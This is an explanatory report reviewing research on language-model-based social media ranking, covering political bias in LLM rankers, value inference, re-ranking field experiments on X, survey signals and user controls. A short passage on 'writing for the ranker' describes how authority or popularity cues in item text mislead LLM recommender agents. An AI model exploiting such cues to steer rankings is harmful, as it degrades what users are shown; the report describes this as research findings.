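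The researchers suggest that election videos also discuss the economy, abortion and immigration, which makes the topic less distinct, so the models rely on political alignment instead. The embedding ranking followed topic in all three cases.

In a second experiment, every candidate video was on the same topic as the viewing history, and all the rankings favoured the viewer's side. For moderately right-wing histories, the rankings also placed strongly right-wing videos above moderately right-wing ones on immigration and elections, but did the reverse on abortion. The plain prompt does not mention politics, so a company that asks only for a good match could end up showing some people more extreme versions of what they already watch.

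### Inferring values from a video

A model might look for things other than politics in a post. Several teams use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which sorts human motives into basic values such as achievement, tradition and caring. The theory arranges these values in a circle, with compatible ones close together and conflicting ones opposite each other.

*Individualized Value Discovery using LLMs for Short Video Recommendation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to simulate users and infer the values they would perceive in each short video. The researchers added these values to two existing recommenders, including SASRec, and report better performance in computational tests. They plan field experiments with real users. So far, the simulations show only what the language model expects people to perceive. Adding the values to SASRec changes its input but not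 its objective.

The approach depends on inferring values accurately, which is hard even for text. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 Americans to rate the values expressed in posts from X. Everyone who rated a post saying that not all disabilities are visible agreed that it expressed concern for equality, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. The table shows how closely different ratings matched an individual's, where 1 means the same ranking of values and 0 means no relation.

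| Compared with one person's ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Another person | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o, unmodified | 0.165 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o, trained on posts where people agreed | 0.294 |
| The same model, adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

The measure gives low scores to posts that express few values, so the comparison between rows matters more than the absolute scores. An unmodified model predicted a person's view less well than a random stranger's view did. After training, and given each person's answers to 25 calibration questions, the model predicted that person's view better than the average of the other raters did. A platform that applies one set of value labels to everyone would lose that last improvement.

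Video adds further difficulties. In *The Value of Nothing* (Starovolsky-Shitrit, Neduva and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators labeled 885 TikToks by influencers popular with children and teenagers. In one, a gamer repeatedly fails to return a professional's tennis serves. The annotators judged that the video endorses achievement, because the gamer keeps trying, and goes against "face", the value of avoiding humiliation.

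The best method used Gemini 1.5 Pro to turn each video into a written script and then find the values in it. It scored 0.45 on a scale where 1 means finding every value with no false alarms. The model scored 0.40 when given the video directly. The methods were generally worse at finding values that a video mocks or violates than those it endorses, which is a serious weakness on a platform full of pranks and irony. Newer models may do better. The researchers also warn that advertisers and influencers could use the same technique to target young people.

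Some researchers have gone further and re-ranked feeds by such scores, as in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025).

### Machine-written posts

A language model that ranks posts may favour text written by language models. The closest evidence comes from search. Several studies found that neural retrievers, which match documents to a query by meaning, ranked machine-written passages above human-written ones that said much the same thing.

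Later work suggests that this preference is learned and can be reversed. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), a retriever called Contriever strongly preferred human text after training on human-written passages, and machine text after training on machine-written versions of them. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) traces the preference to training examples in which the relevant documents also tend to be more fluent. A retriever trained on such examples can learn to favor fluency itself, and therefore machine text, which tends to be very fluent.

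By contrast, older keyword search favours human-written documents when a person wrote the query and machine-written ones when a language model rephrased it, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

These tests used search queries, which a feed doesn't have, so the size of any such preference on social media is unknown. If machine-written posts fill the training data, the next retriever could learn to rank them higher, creating a feedback loop. A feed trained on user behaviour could also promote machine-written posts without any model reading them, if people respond to them more. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) reports such a link, though people who use AI to write may differ from other users in many ways.

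### Writing for the ranker

Ordinary wording, as well as hidden instructions, can sway a model that ranks items. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that adding cues of authority or popularity to item descriptions made language models, including recent ones, choose worse items. The tests covered choices such as which product to recommend, so they don't show how often such cues would work in a feed.

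A ranker trained on behaviour can correct such mistakes once readers ignore the post, but a feed that relies only on the model's judgment can't.

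## Field experiments: re-ranking real feeds by what posts say

The simulations had no real readers, so measuring how a ranking affects people requires changing the feeds they actually use. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes that this generally requires the platform's collaboration, which is rare. Researchers have now found a way to do it with only the users' consent.

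### Changing a feed from inside the browser

A browser extension is a small program that people add to their web browser, such as an ad blocker. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to the method, describes how an extension can change a feed. When a participant opens X, the extension intercepts the batch of posts X has sent before they appear on the screen. It passes them to the researchers' server, where a language model scores each one. The server sorts the posts by score, and the browser displays them as though X had sent them in that order. The extension can also add posts, rewrite them or alter their like counts.

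The method works only in browsers on computers, while most social media use happens on phones. It also starts from posts that the platform has already selected. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) suggest using open platforms such as Bluesky instead, where researchers can run their own recommender. Results from Bluesky would describe its users, who may differ from those of other platforms.

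### Ten days on X

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to change how much political hostility people saw on X. "Affective polarization" is dislike of the other party's supporters rather than disagreement about policy.

Their ranking rule had a forerunner in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), which turned social scientists' measures of people's anti-democratic attitudes into an objective for ranking a feed. For example, a language model can rate whether a post supports political violence, just as a survey measures whether a person does. The model's scores matched those of trained annotators about as well as the annotators matched each other, and ranking a fixed feed by these scores reduced partisan animosity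 in a lab setting.

For the live experiment, a model first picked out the political posts and then checked the text of each one for eight attitudes:

- animosity towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to bipartisan cooperation
- social distrust
- social distance (not wanting contact with the other side)
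- biased evaluation of politicised facts

The model flagged any post that expressed at least four of them. At the start, flagged posts made up about 11% of what participants saw.

The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans, recruited in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign. The extension left every feed unchanged for three days, then altered some feeds for the next seven. The researchers ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed all flagged posts far down the feed, a median of 22 per person per day. In the other, with 529 people, it added about five flagged posts a day, which came from other participants' feeds and matched the reader's politics.

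The researchers asked people how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, both in short surveys inside the feed and in a longer one after the experiment. In the feed surveys, they also asked about emotions, scored out of 100. The table shows differences from the control groups, as reported in the preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024).

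| | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Increasing and reducing exposure shifted feelings in opposite directions, which makes chance a less likely explanation than it would be for either result alone. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, and neither change in exposure affected how calm or excited people felt.

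Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth to about three years of the national trend in polarisation. That trend is slow, and the change of two points out of 100 is a small shift for any one person. The estimate is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the group with fewer flagged posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice as large as reported.

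The similar size of the two effects is a little surprising, since one group's exposure fell by 91% while the other's rose by only 23%. Perhaps the added posts had more influence because they came from the reader's own side. The margins of error are also wide, so the true effects may differ in size more than the estimates do.

The sample probably made effects easier to find. Participants received $20, had to use X on a computer, and qualified only if at least 5% of their feed was about politics or social issues, which ruled out about a quarter of those screened. They knew the researchers would alter their feeds but, according to The Decoder, not in which direction. Afterwards, 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience, so few were probably giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

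The result matters for content-reading recommenders because earlier experiments with cruder changes to feeds found no effect on polarisation. During the 2020 election, experiments on Facebook and Instagram replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, or showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources. Both changes alter the amount of hostility in a feed only indirectly. For example, a rule based on the source treats a calm argument and a call for violence alike if both come from a like-minded source.

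### Six months on three platforms

A week is too short to show whether such an effect lasts. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report a much longer experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X, from September 2024 to February 2025. They invited other researchers to propose rankings, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of these five rankings or to a control group. The results below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another.

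| Ranking | Change to the feed | Change in polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same, and moves down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones where liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
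| Diverse Approval | Replaces posts on political and social issues with ones that a model expects both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Adds news on the user's topics from 95 credible and politically varied outlets | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. A shift of that size would move someone at the 50th percentile to about the 51st. Put another way, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party.

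All five estimates were in the same direction, and the overall effect is similar in size to the result from X. But the researchers tested ten main outcomes, and the effect on polarisation only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points. Well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side and support for partisan violence did not measurably change. The result on violence matters if the goal of reducing polarisation is to prevent violence. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find little evidence of a link between polarisation and violence.

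In the longer experiment, about 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. The researchers found no sign that those who left differed from those who stayed. The sample leaned Democratic (62%), and the extension again did not change feeds on phones.

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because phone feeds would change too and creators would have a reason to post differently. An extension used by a few thousand people can't affect what everyone else writes. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, similarly argues that people gradually learn from engagement ranking what kind of post spreads. Stray and colleagues' expectation is reasonable, though creators might also game the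 classifier.

### Does less hostility cost attention?

A platform that sells advertising will want to know whether people use a calmer feed less. In their preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time on X, visits, likes or reposts, though they had sized the experiment to detect changes in feelings. Reports on the published version describe a small drop in engagement. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, but reacted at slightly higher rates to the posts they saw.

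The clearest evidence that filtering posts by content can reduce engagement comes from an experiment that removed posts instead of re-ranking them. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Stalinski and co-authors used a browser extension to hide toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time on these platforms, viewed less content and saw fewer advertisements, and they moved some of their time to other social media that the extension didn't cover. Their own posts also became less toxic. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxic content keeps people engaged partly by making them curious.

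In the six-month experiment, daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit but rose by 19 seconds on X. Stray and colleagues argue that X's ranking was therefore not the best available, even for holding attention. However, one ranking, Diverse Approval, reduced time on X. The overall increase on X also seems to conflict with the loss reported in the published version of the ten-day experiment. The rankings differed, and people may respond differently over six months than over one week, but neither experiment shows which explains the discrepancy.

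These changes would hardly matter to a user but could matter to a company. For someone who spends 20 minutes a day on Facebook, 22 seconds is nearly 2% of that time, and Kuaishou's engineers consider a 0.1% change significant. Most of the evidence suggests that reducing hostility lowers engagement somewhat. X may be an exception, and a company would have to test its own feed to learn how engagement would change there.

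Some users also liked the new feeds slightly less. An index of experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 standard deviations in the six-month study, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Those two rankings may have displaced posts that people valued, or people may dislike reading more news and more challenges to their views. The version that moved toxic posts down reduced polarisation without a significant loss on this index, which makes it the most promising of the five. Northwestern University (2026) similarly reports a study in which more diverse feeds reduced exposure to toxic content while people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

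### Whose idea of a better feed?

The researchers in these experiments decided what counted as an improvement. Stray and colleagues say they aimed to make conflict constructive, without eliminating it or enforcing agreement. But constructive and destructive conflict are hard to tell apart in individual cases. A post warning that a candidate would ignore an election result might be partisan animosity or a fair warning, depending on the candidate. To flag "biased evaluation of politicised facts", a model has to assess what the facts are, and models show political leanings when they choose posts.

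Requiring a post to express four of the eight attitudes before moving it down should spare many borderline posts. Piccardi and colleagues also found similar effects on readers in both parties, which is reassuring but doesn't establish that the model flagged left-wing and right-wing posts equally fairly. Participants had agreed to take part in research, whereas a platform could apply the same rule to hundreds of millions of people who had not. Piccardi (2025), in *Down-ranking Polarizing Content Lowers Emotional Temperature on Social Media*, stresses that the extension moved posts down rather than removing them, but this makes little difference to people who read only the top of their feed.

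### Letting people set the weights

One response is to let each user choose the values. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues built a system for this in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, using a version of Schwartz's theory with 19 values. GPT-4o receives a post's text, images and links, along with definitions of all the values, and scores the post from 0 to 6 on each. On average, its scores differed from the consensus of human raters by 0.95 points, slightly less than a single human rater's did (1.07).

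Users give each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × value score)

Suppose someone wants more caring (weight 1), a little more achievement (0.5) and less power (−1). The value scores here are invented.

| | Caring | Achievement | Power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair guide | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Boxer thanks a coach after winning a title | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
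| Filmed quarrel | 0 | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The boxer's post expresses more of what this person wants than the guide does, but also some of what they don't want, so the two tie. The system leaves tied posts in X's order. A joke that expresses none of the three values would score 0, below the guide, so this kind of ranking tends to fill a feed with posts that express some value strongly. A post that has nothing to do with caring and one that expresses contempt for it both score 0 for caring, and no setting of the sliders can separate them.

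The researchers then tested whether people could recognise the re-ranked feeds. An extension collected posts from each participant's own X feed, and a replica of the site showed them in two versions side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by values. In the first study, 141 people tried to pick the feed with more of a value they held strongly. They chose correctly 76.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 89.7% for caring but about chance (47.1%) for "respect", meaning not upsetting others.

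In the second study, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Overall, they recognised their feed 63.4% of the time. The rate was 72.6% for those who moved one slider and 61.5% for those who moved more than one, which is only modestly better than chance. Users who adjust several sliders would therefore struggle to notice if the platform ignored their settings.

The studies also don't show that anyone preferred the new feed, or that they would prefer it after a month of use. Participants compared lists of 20 posts in a single session. With this system, the researchers no longer choose the weights, but they still choose the list of values, and the model determines which posts express them.

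### Short video

Almost all of this evidence comes from posts that a model can judge mainly by their words, but *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested an extension that analyses YouTube Shorts as people watch them. Users describe what they want to see more of or avoid, such as "scientific fun facts" or "video games". When the extension can't tell whether a video matches, it asks the user and refines the description. It also suggests new preferences, for instance after someone watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one.

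Compass inserts and removes videos, and it also simulates viewing behaviour that fits the user's stated wishes so that YouTube's own recommender learns from it. Unlike ordinary re-ranking, this can change which videos YouTube retrieves.

In a ten-day study, videos that people wanted made up 49.3% of the feed with Compass and 20.3% with a version that waited for users to act. Users of that version refined their preferences 0.14 times on average, compared with 11.5 times for Compass users. The study had only 15 participants, split between the two versions, so the percentages could easily be quite different in a larger group. The gap in how often people refined their preferences is harder to attribute to chance, and suggests that a settings page alone would change few people's feeds.

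A much larger experiment shows how a recommender's own learning can make a well-meant change backfire. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign to reduce late-night use of a major short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of videos of celebrities urging people to sleep. Randomly chosen users who could receive this boost used the app 14.75% more late at night, and 2.18% more overall, during the campaign week.

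Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some of these users less celebrity content than they would have watched. The reminders produced new engagement signals, and the recommender responded with more videos of that kind. A model that analysed the videos could have correctly labelled them all as sleep reminders, but the ranking still learned from what people watched. Use stayed higher for weeks after the platform ended the boost, which an experiment that stopped with the campaign would have missed.

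## Surveys and user controls: what people say they want from a feed

Nobody asked the people who got more celebrity videos after the sleep reminders whether they wanted those videos. Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people choose, and stated preferences, which are what people say they want. Feeds rely mainly on revealed preferences, because every swipe provides more data about them. Stated preferences have to come from surveys or from controls that users find and bother to use.

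### The values that X amplified

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared what X users care about with what the "For You" feed promotes. The Stanford-led study covered 715 active users in the United States, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. In September and October 2024, participants installed a browser extension that collected their feeds. They also completed a questionnaire on Schwartz's 19 values. The questionnaire didn't cover interests such as football or plumbing, so the study can't show whether X shows people the subjects that interest them.

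A language model scored the values expressed in posts from accounts each person followed. The researchers then estimated which values made these posts more likely to appear in the "For You" feed, an effect they call amplification. Using only followed accounts separates the algorithm's effect from people's choice of whom to follow, but it leaves out posts from accounts they don't follow, which make up a large part of the feed.

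They compared each person's ranking of the values with how strongly the posts expressed them, using a correlation where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Posts from followed accounts matched people's values fairly well (0.302). The values the algorithm amplified ran slightly against people's own (−0.150). It favoured posts expressing tradition, rule-following and the security of society, and demoted posts expressing caring and dependability.

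| Compared with a person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values people thought it amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

In a repeat of the study, the correlation for amplified values was again negative for Democrats (−0.199) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.037), so the mismatch is much better established for Democrats.

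The last three rows suggest an explanation. People like and repost what fits their values, but they also reply to posts that annoy them, and X's formula at the time weighted predicted replies heavily. Someone who replies to an annoying post could then get more posts like it, and reply to those too. Epstein and colleagues say that future work must test this causally. They have little data on it themselves, with only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, of which 6.8% (about 65) were replies.

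Stanford HAI's press article on the study, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), claims that the feed drifts further from what people care about as the algorithm gets better at interpreting their behaviour. The study does not support this, because it took one snapshot of the feeds and did not compare a weaker algorithm with a stronger one.

X has also changed its ranking since the study. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, told critics that the company knew angry replies were bringing people more ragebait. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier said that X had recently multiplied the weight of predicted replies to friends' posts by 15, and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. He gave no data in his post, so outsiders can't check the size of the fall. But the change fits the study's explanation,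 since people are less likely to pick a fight when replying to a friend.

### Asking about each tweet

An earlier study, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), asked people about particular posts instead of general values. In February 2023, it collected the top ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-based feed for each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

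The table shows how the engagement-based set differed from the recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's or the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

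Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the latest tweets. The algorithm did worse only on politics. This result is less unfavorable to the algorithm than the negative correlation in the later study, but the two can both be right, since someone who ranks power last among their values may still enjoy boxing. How far a feed departs from what people say they want depends a good deal on what a researcher asks them.

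Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on the answers. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's engagement-based feed. But nearly all the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and readers felt no warmer towards it than they did with Twitter's feed.

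A small change made hostile tweets much rarer without showing people more tweets from their own side. When two tweets had the same rating, the researchers put the less hostile one first instead of choosing at random. Readers' preferences still decided most of the order.

The simulation may understate what a platform could do because it had only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them selected for engagement. People might welcome civil posts from the other side if the pool included them. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats.

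### A survey layer for Facebook Reels

Researchers writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute know of no platform that asks users about every post they see. Instead, companies collect answers from a few users and predict how most others would respond, as YouTube did with its star ratings. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) lists other examples, including Facebook models that predict whether people would call a post "worth your time" or "inspirational".

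Meta has described its newer system for Facebook Reels in some detail. It works in four steps:

1. Every day, Facebook picks viewing sessions at random and asks one question: to what extent does this video match your interests, from 1 to 5?
2. Engineers weight the answers to correct for who saw the question and who chose to answer it, then reduce each answer to a yes or a no.
3. They train a small model to predict that yes or no. Its inputs include the main ranking model's existing predictions, along with information about the user and the content.
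4. The resulting probability goes into the ranking formula. Videos with a high probability get a modest boost, and videos with a low one move down. Meta also uses the predictions in retrieval, to find more videos that suit the user.

The third step lets Meta work with thousands of survey answers a day rather than billions. The main model has already learned from everything people watch and like, so the small one only has to learn which patterns go with a "yes". In the running example, the quarrel video had a 70% chance of being watched to the end and a 6% chance of being liked, compared with 60% and 10% for the repair guide. If survey answers show that people often watch a video without pressing "like" when it doesn't suit them, the small model can lower the quarrel video's score without analyzing the footage.

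Meta compared the model's predictions with real survey answers, and with the rule of thumb it had used before to guess people's interests.

| | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that were correct | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Videos marked as a match that people agreed were a match | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Real matches that the system found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

More than half of the videos the old rule marked as matches were not matches, and the new model is still wrong about more than a third of the videos it marks.

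In live tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta doesn't define total engagement here, but it probably counts actions such as likes and shares rather than time, because 5.2% is far larger than the fractions of a percent in other companies' tests.

The better ratings show that the model generalises to people who were not in its training data. They are weaker evidence that users are better off, because Meta trained the model to raise that rating. The drop in violations is more independent evidence, but it is very small.

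### Interests and benefit

A video can match someone's interests without doing them any good. A person who is trying to stop gambling might truthfully rate a betting video five out of five for matching their interests. The question also covers only one video at a time, so the ratings don't show whether forty repair videos in one evening were too many. Asking whether a video was "worth your time" comes closer to measuring benefit, though people may find that harder to answer in the middle of a feed.

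Experimental evidence suggests that questionnaire answers depend too much on wording to directly reflect users' true satisfaction, which is how *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats them. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the content they actually wanted, and enjoyed it more, but they felt their time was better spent with the ideal recommendations and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again.

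Both kinds of recommendation were based on stated preferences, so asking people what they want isn't enough to get past their impulses. "Does this match your interests?" seems closer to the question about actual wants. In the earlier model, either the impulsive or the reflective side of a person could answer it.

A platform that judges its tests by retention might adopt ideal recommendations for business reasons if they keep people coming back, even if they lose some clicks today. Meta reports that its survey model improved both retention and engagement, so it hasn't yet had to choose between the survey score and its usual goals. A case where better ratings lowered engagement would show much more about Meta's priorities.

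People choose differently when they have time to think. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted reliable news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When asked to put together a news feed for an invented person, participants favoured accuracy and variety, balanced against what that person would find relevant and entertaining. They considered the result better and more satisfying than a feed designed for engagement.

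Kim and colleagues had participants choose for someone else to reduce the temptation to give answers that look good. This may also have made virtuous choices easier, because participants didn't have to live with them. The study included only people who showed a gap, leaving out four who did not, so it explains how such people think but can't show how common they are.

### Telling the feed in words

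Users can also state their preferences outside surveys. Language models have made this easier, according to an essay by Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*. People can't read embeddings, but a language model can now describe a cluster of similar posts in a phrase such as "men's fashion". The app can then show users a list of their inferred interests and let them correct it.

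Instagram calls this control Your Algorithm, or Your Algo. It began as a test on Reels in October 2025, and RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users* (2025) reported that Instagram had extended it to all American users. It reached the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June, according to *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (Hutchinson, 2026).

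In October, Facebook also added a chatbot prompt where people can type what they want to see (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). On Threads, Meta's text-based app, users write a public post beginning "Dear Algo", for example to ask for more posts about podcasts (PPC Land, *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*). The Threads feature launched in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Because the request is public, it is less suitable for sensitive subjects, such as asking to see less about miscarriage.

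X's version is much less certain. Tubefilter's *What would happen if you could talk directly to the recommendation algorithm?* (2025) reported Musk's promise in September 2025 that by November, "or certainly December", users would be able to adjust their feeds by asking Grok, but the report doesn't show that the feature launched. X doesn't list written requests among its ranking model's inputs, although a request could take effect elsewhere, for instance by changing which topics the system retrieves.

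| Control | Status | What a request changes |
|---|---|---|
| Your Algorithm, Instagram | Live on Reels, Explore and the main feed | Topics |
| Your Algorithm, Facebook | Live, with typed requests since October 2026 | Topics, with extra weight for a limited period |
| Dear Algo, Threads | Live, at first in four countries | Topics, for three days |
| Asking Grok, X | Promised for late 2025, launch unconfirmed | Unknown |

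None of these announcements gives the number of people who use the controls. Meta has reported retention of over 80% among users of Shape Your Feed, another Facebook control. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how widely the tool is used. If 1% of Facebook users tried it and 80% of them carried on, only 0.8% would be steering their feed. People who look for such a control are also likely to be unusually keen on having one, so retention might be lower if everyone received it. In the small Compass study, users who had to take the initiative hardly ever refined their preferences.

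### A new topic or a new objective

Meta's *User Control* page describes Your Algorithm and Dear Algo as ways to enter "preferences for interest topics". *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) adds that a new interest on Facebook gets extra weight for a limited period. Meta doesn't say how large the extra weight is, or how it compares with the weight given to the user's viewing history.

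A hypothetical example shows why the distinction between topics and objectives matters. Suppose a user asks for more plumbing videos, and the feed multiplies each one's engagement score by 1.5. The candidates are a repair guide, a quarrel, and a prank in which somebody bursts a pipe.

| | Score before the request | Score after it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair guide | 1.35 | 2.03 |
| Burst-pipe prank | 1.60 | 2.40 |
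| Filmed quarrel | 1.71 | 1.71 |

The request moves both plumbing videos above the quarrel. But the prank still ranks above the guide, because within the topic the feed continues to choose whatever it predicts will hold attention. The user may have wanted to learn how to mend a tap, but they can't specify that with a list of topics.

A control over the objective would have to change how the feed ranks two videos on the same subject. The sliders in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* do this by replacing the engagement score with the user's weights on values, which produces a substantially different order. Meta's survey layer also changes the objective, but only modestly, and the company decides by how much. Mosseri writes that Instagram is working on letting users request people, moods and types of content. A request for "calm, practical videos" would come closer to setting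 an objective than a request for "plumbing", provided that it carries enough weight to rank those videos above a prank with a higher engagement score.

### Intentions instead of clicks

Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, thinks that language models could end feeds' reliance on impulse. In *AI Can Fix Social Media's Original Sin*, he compares social media to a diner where the waiter sees a customer glance at the cakes and brings cake instead of the omelette they ordered. The menu then changes until it lists only cake. Shipper argues that social media worked this way because clicks were the only sign of intention it could use. A language model can use a written request instead. A request for news from Gaza without partisan jibes, in under 200 words, carries more information than a hundred angry clicks.

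A reader, Oshyan Greene, replied under the essay that companies could always have used explicit preferences but chose not to because catering to impulse made more money. The history partly supports this. Facebook had surveys and "show more" buttons years before it had a chatbot prompt, and still ranked mainly by engagement. But no company could have carried out Shipper's request without a model that can recognise a partisan jibe. Language models remove that technical obstacle, though the commercial incentive to cater to impulse remains. Mosseri, however, says that giving people more control is in Instagram's business interest, and the retention results from surveys make that somewhat believable.

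What people say they want can be partisan. The simulated Twitter feed filtered out attacks on readers' own side but kept attacks on the other. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds matched to people's values could become "value echo chambers", but also guessed, without data, that many people care about seeing a range of views.

What people want also changes over time. Someone who asks for plumbing videos because of a leak will want them for a few days, so it makes sense for that request to expire. But a person who asks for fewer arguments probably wants that for longer than the three days Threads allows. They would have to keep renewing the request, often when their resolve is weakest.

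People seldom use controls to say what they want from a feed. When Facebook introduced Show More and Show Less buttons, Meta (2022) explained that they supplied far fewer examples than likes and other interactions, which supplied billions. A typed request contains more information than a button press but takes more effort. For the great majority of posts, a feed will have no instruction that applies and will have to predict what the user wants from the past behavior of that user or similar ones.

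## Observational studies: effects on users and on their relationships

When users don't say what they want to see, a feed chooses videos based on what they watch. This works badly for someone who keeps watching videos that make them feel worse, perhaps because they are depressed or recovering from an illness. Researchers have looked for such cases by running test accounts, analysing viewing histories that users donate, and comparing survey answers about app use with answers about health.

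No published study appears to isolate the effect of a recommender's analysis of post content on users or their relationships. That would require comparing how two groups of users fared on the same platform, one with a recommender that analyses posts and one without. Platforms run such comparisons but mostly publish only the engagement figures. Most of the data below also predate 2026, when Meta extended its language model to every public post on Instagram. The studies can show what people saw and how they were doing, but any claim about what content analysis contributed is an inference.

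### What TikTok shows after a search for help

Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, tested whether TikTok's recommendations depend more on what people search for or on what they watch. They ran 30 new software-controlled accounts in the first week of January 2026. Half began by searching for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and the other half searched for "depression help" and "mental health advice". Each account then scrolled through about 40 recommended videos a day. GPT-4o mini judged which videos concerned mental health, and each account followed one of three rules. No account liked a video or followed anyone.

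| How the account treated mental health videos | Their share of its feed |
|---|---|
| Watched them for an extra 25 seconds and skipped the rest | about 45% |
| Watched every video for 6–8 seconds | 16–20% |
| Skipped them and lingered on the rest | 11–13% |

The search terms hardly changed these shares, but they did change the balance between supportive and potentially harmful videos. Among accounts that lingered, those that had searched for help received more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, while those that had expressed distress received more potentially harmful ones. The accounts that had searched for help still received some potentially harmful videos, including some about suicide or self-harm.

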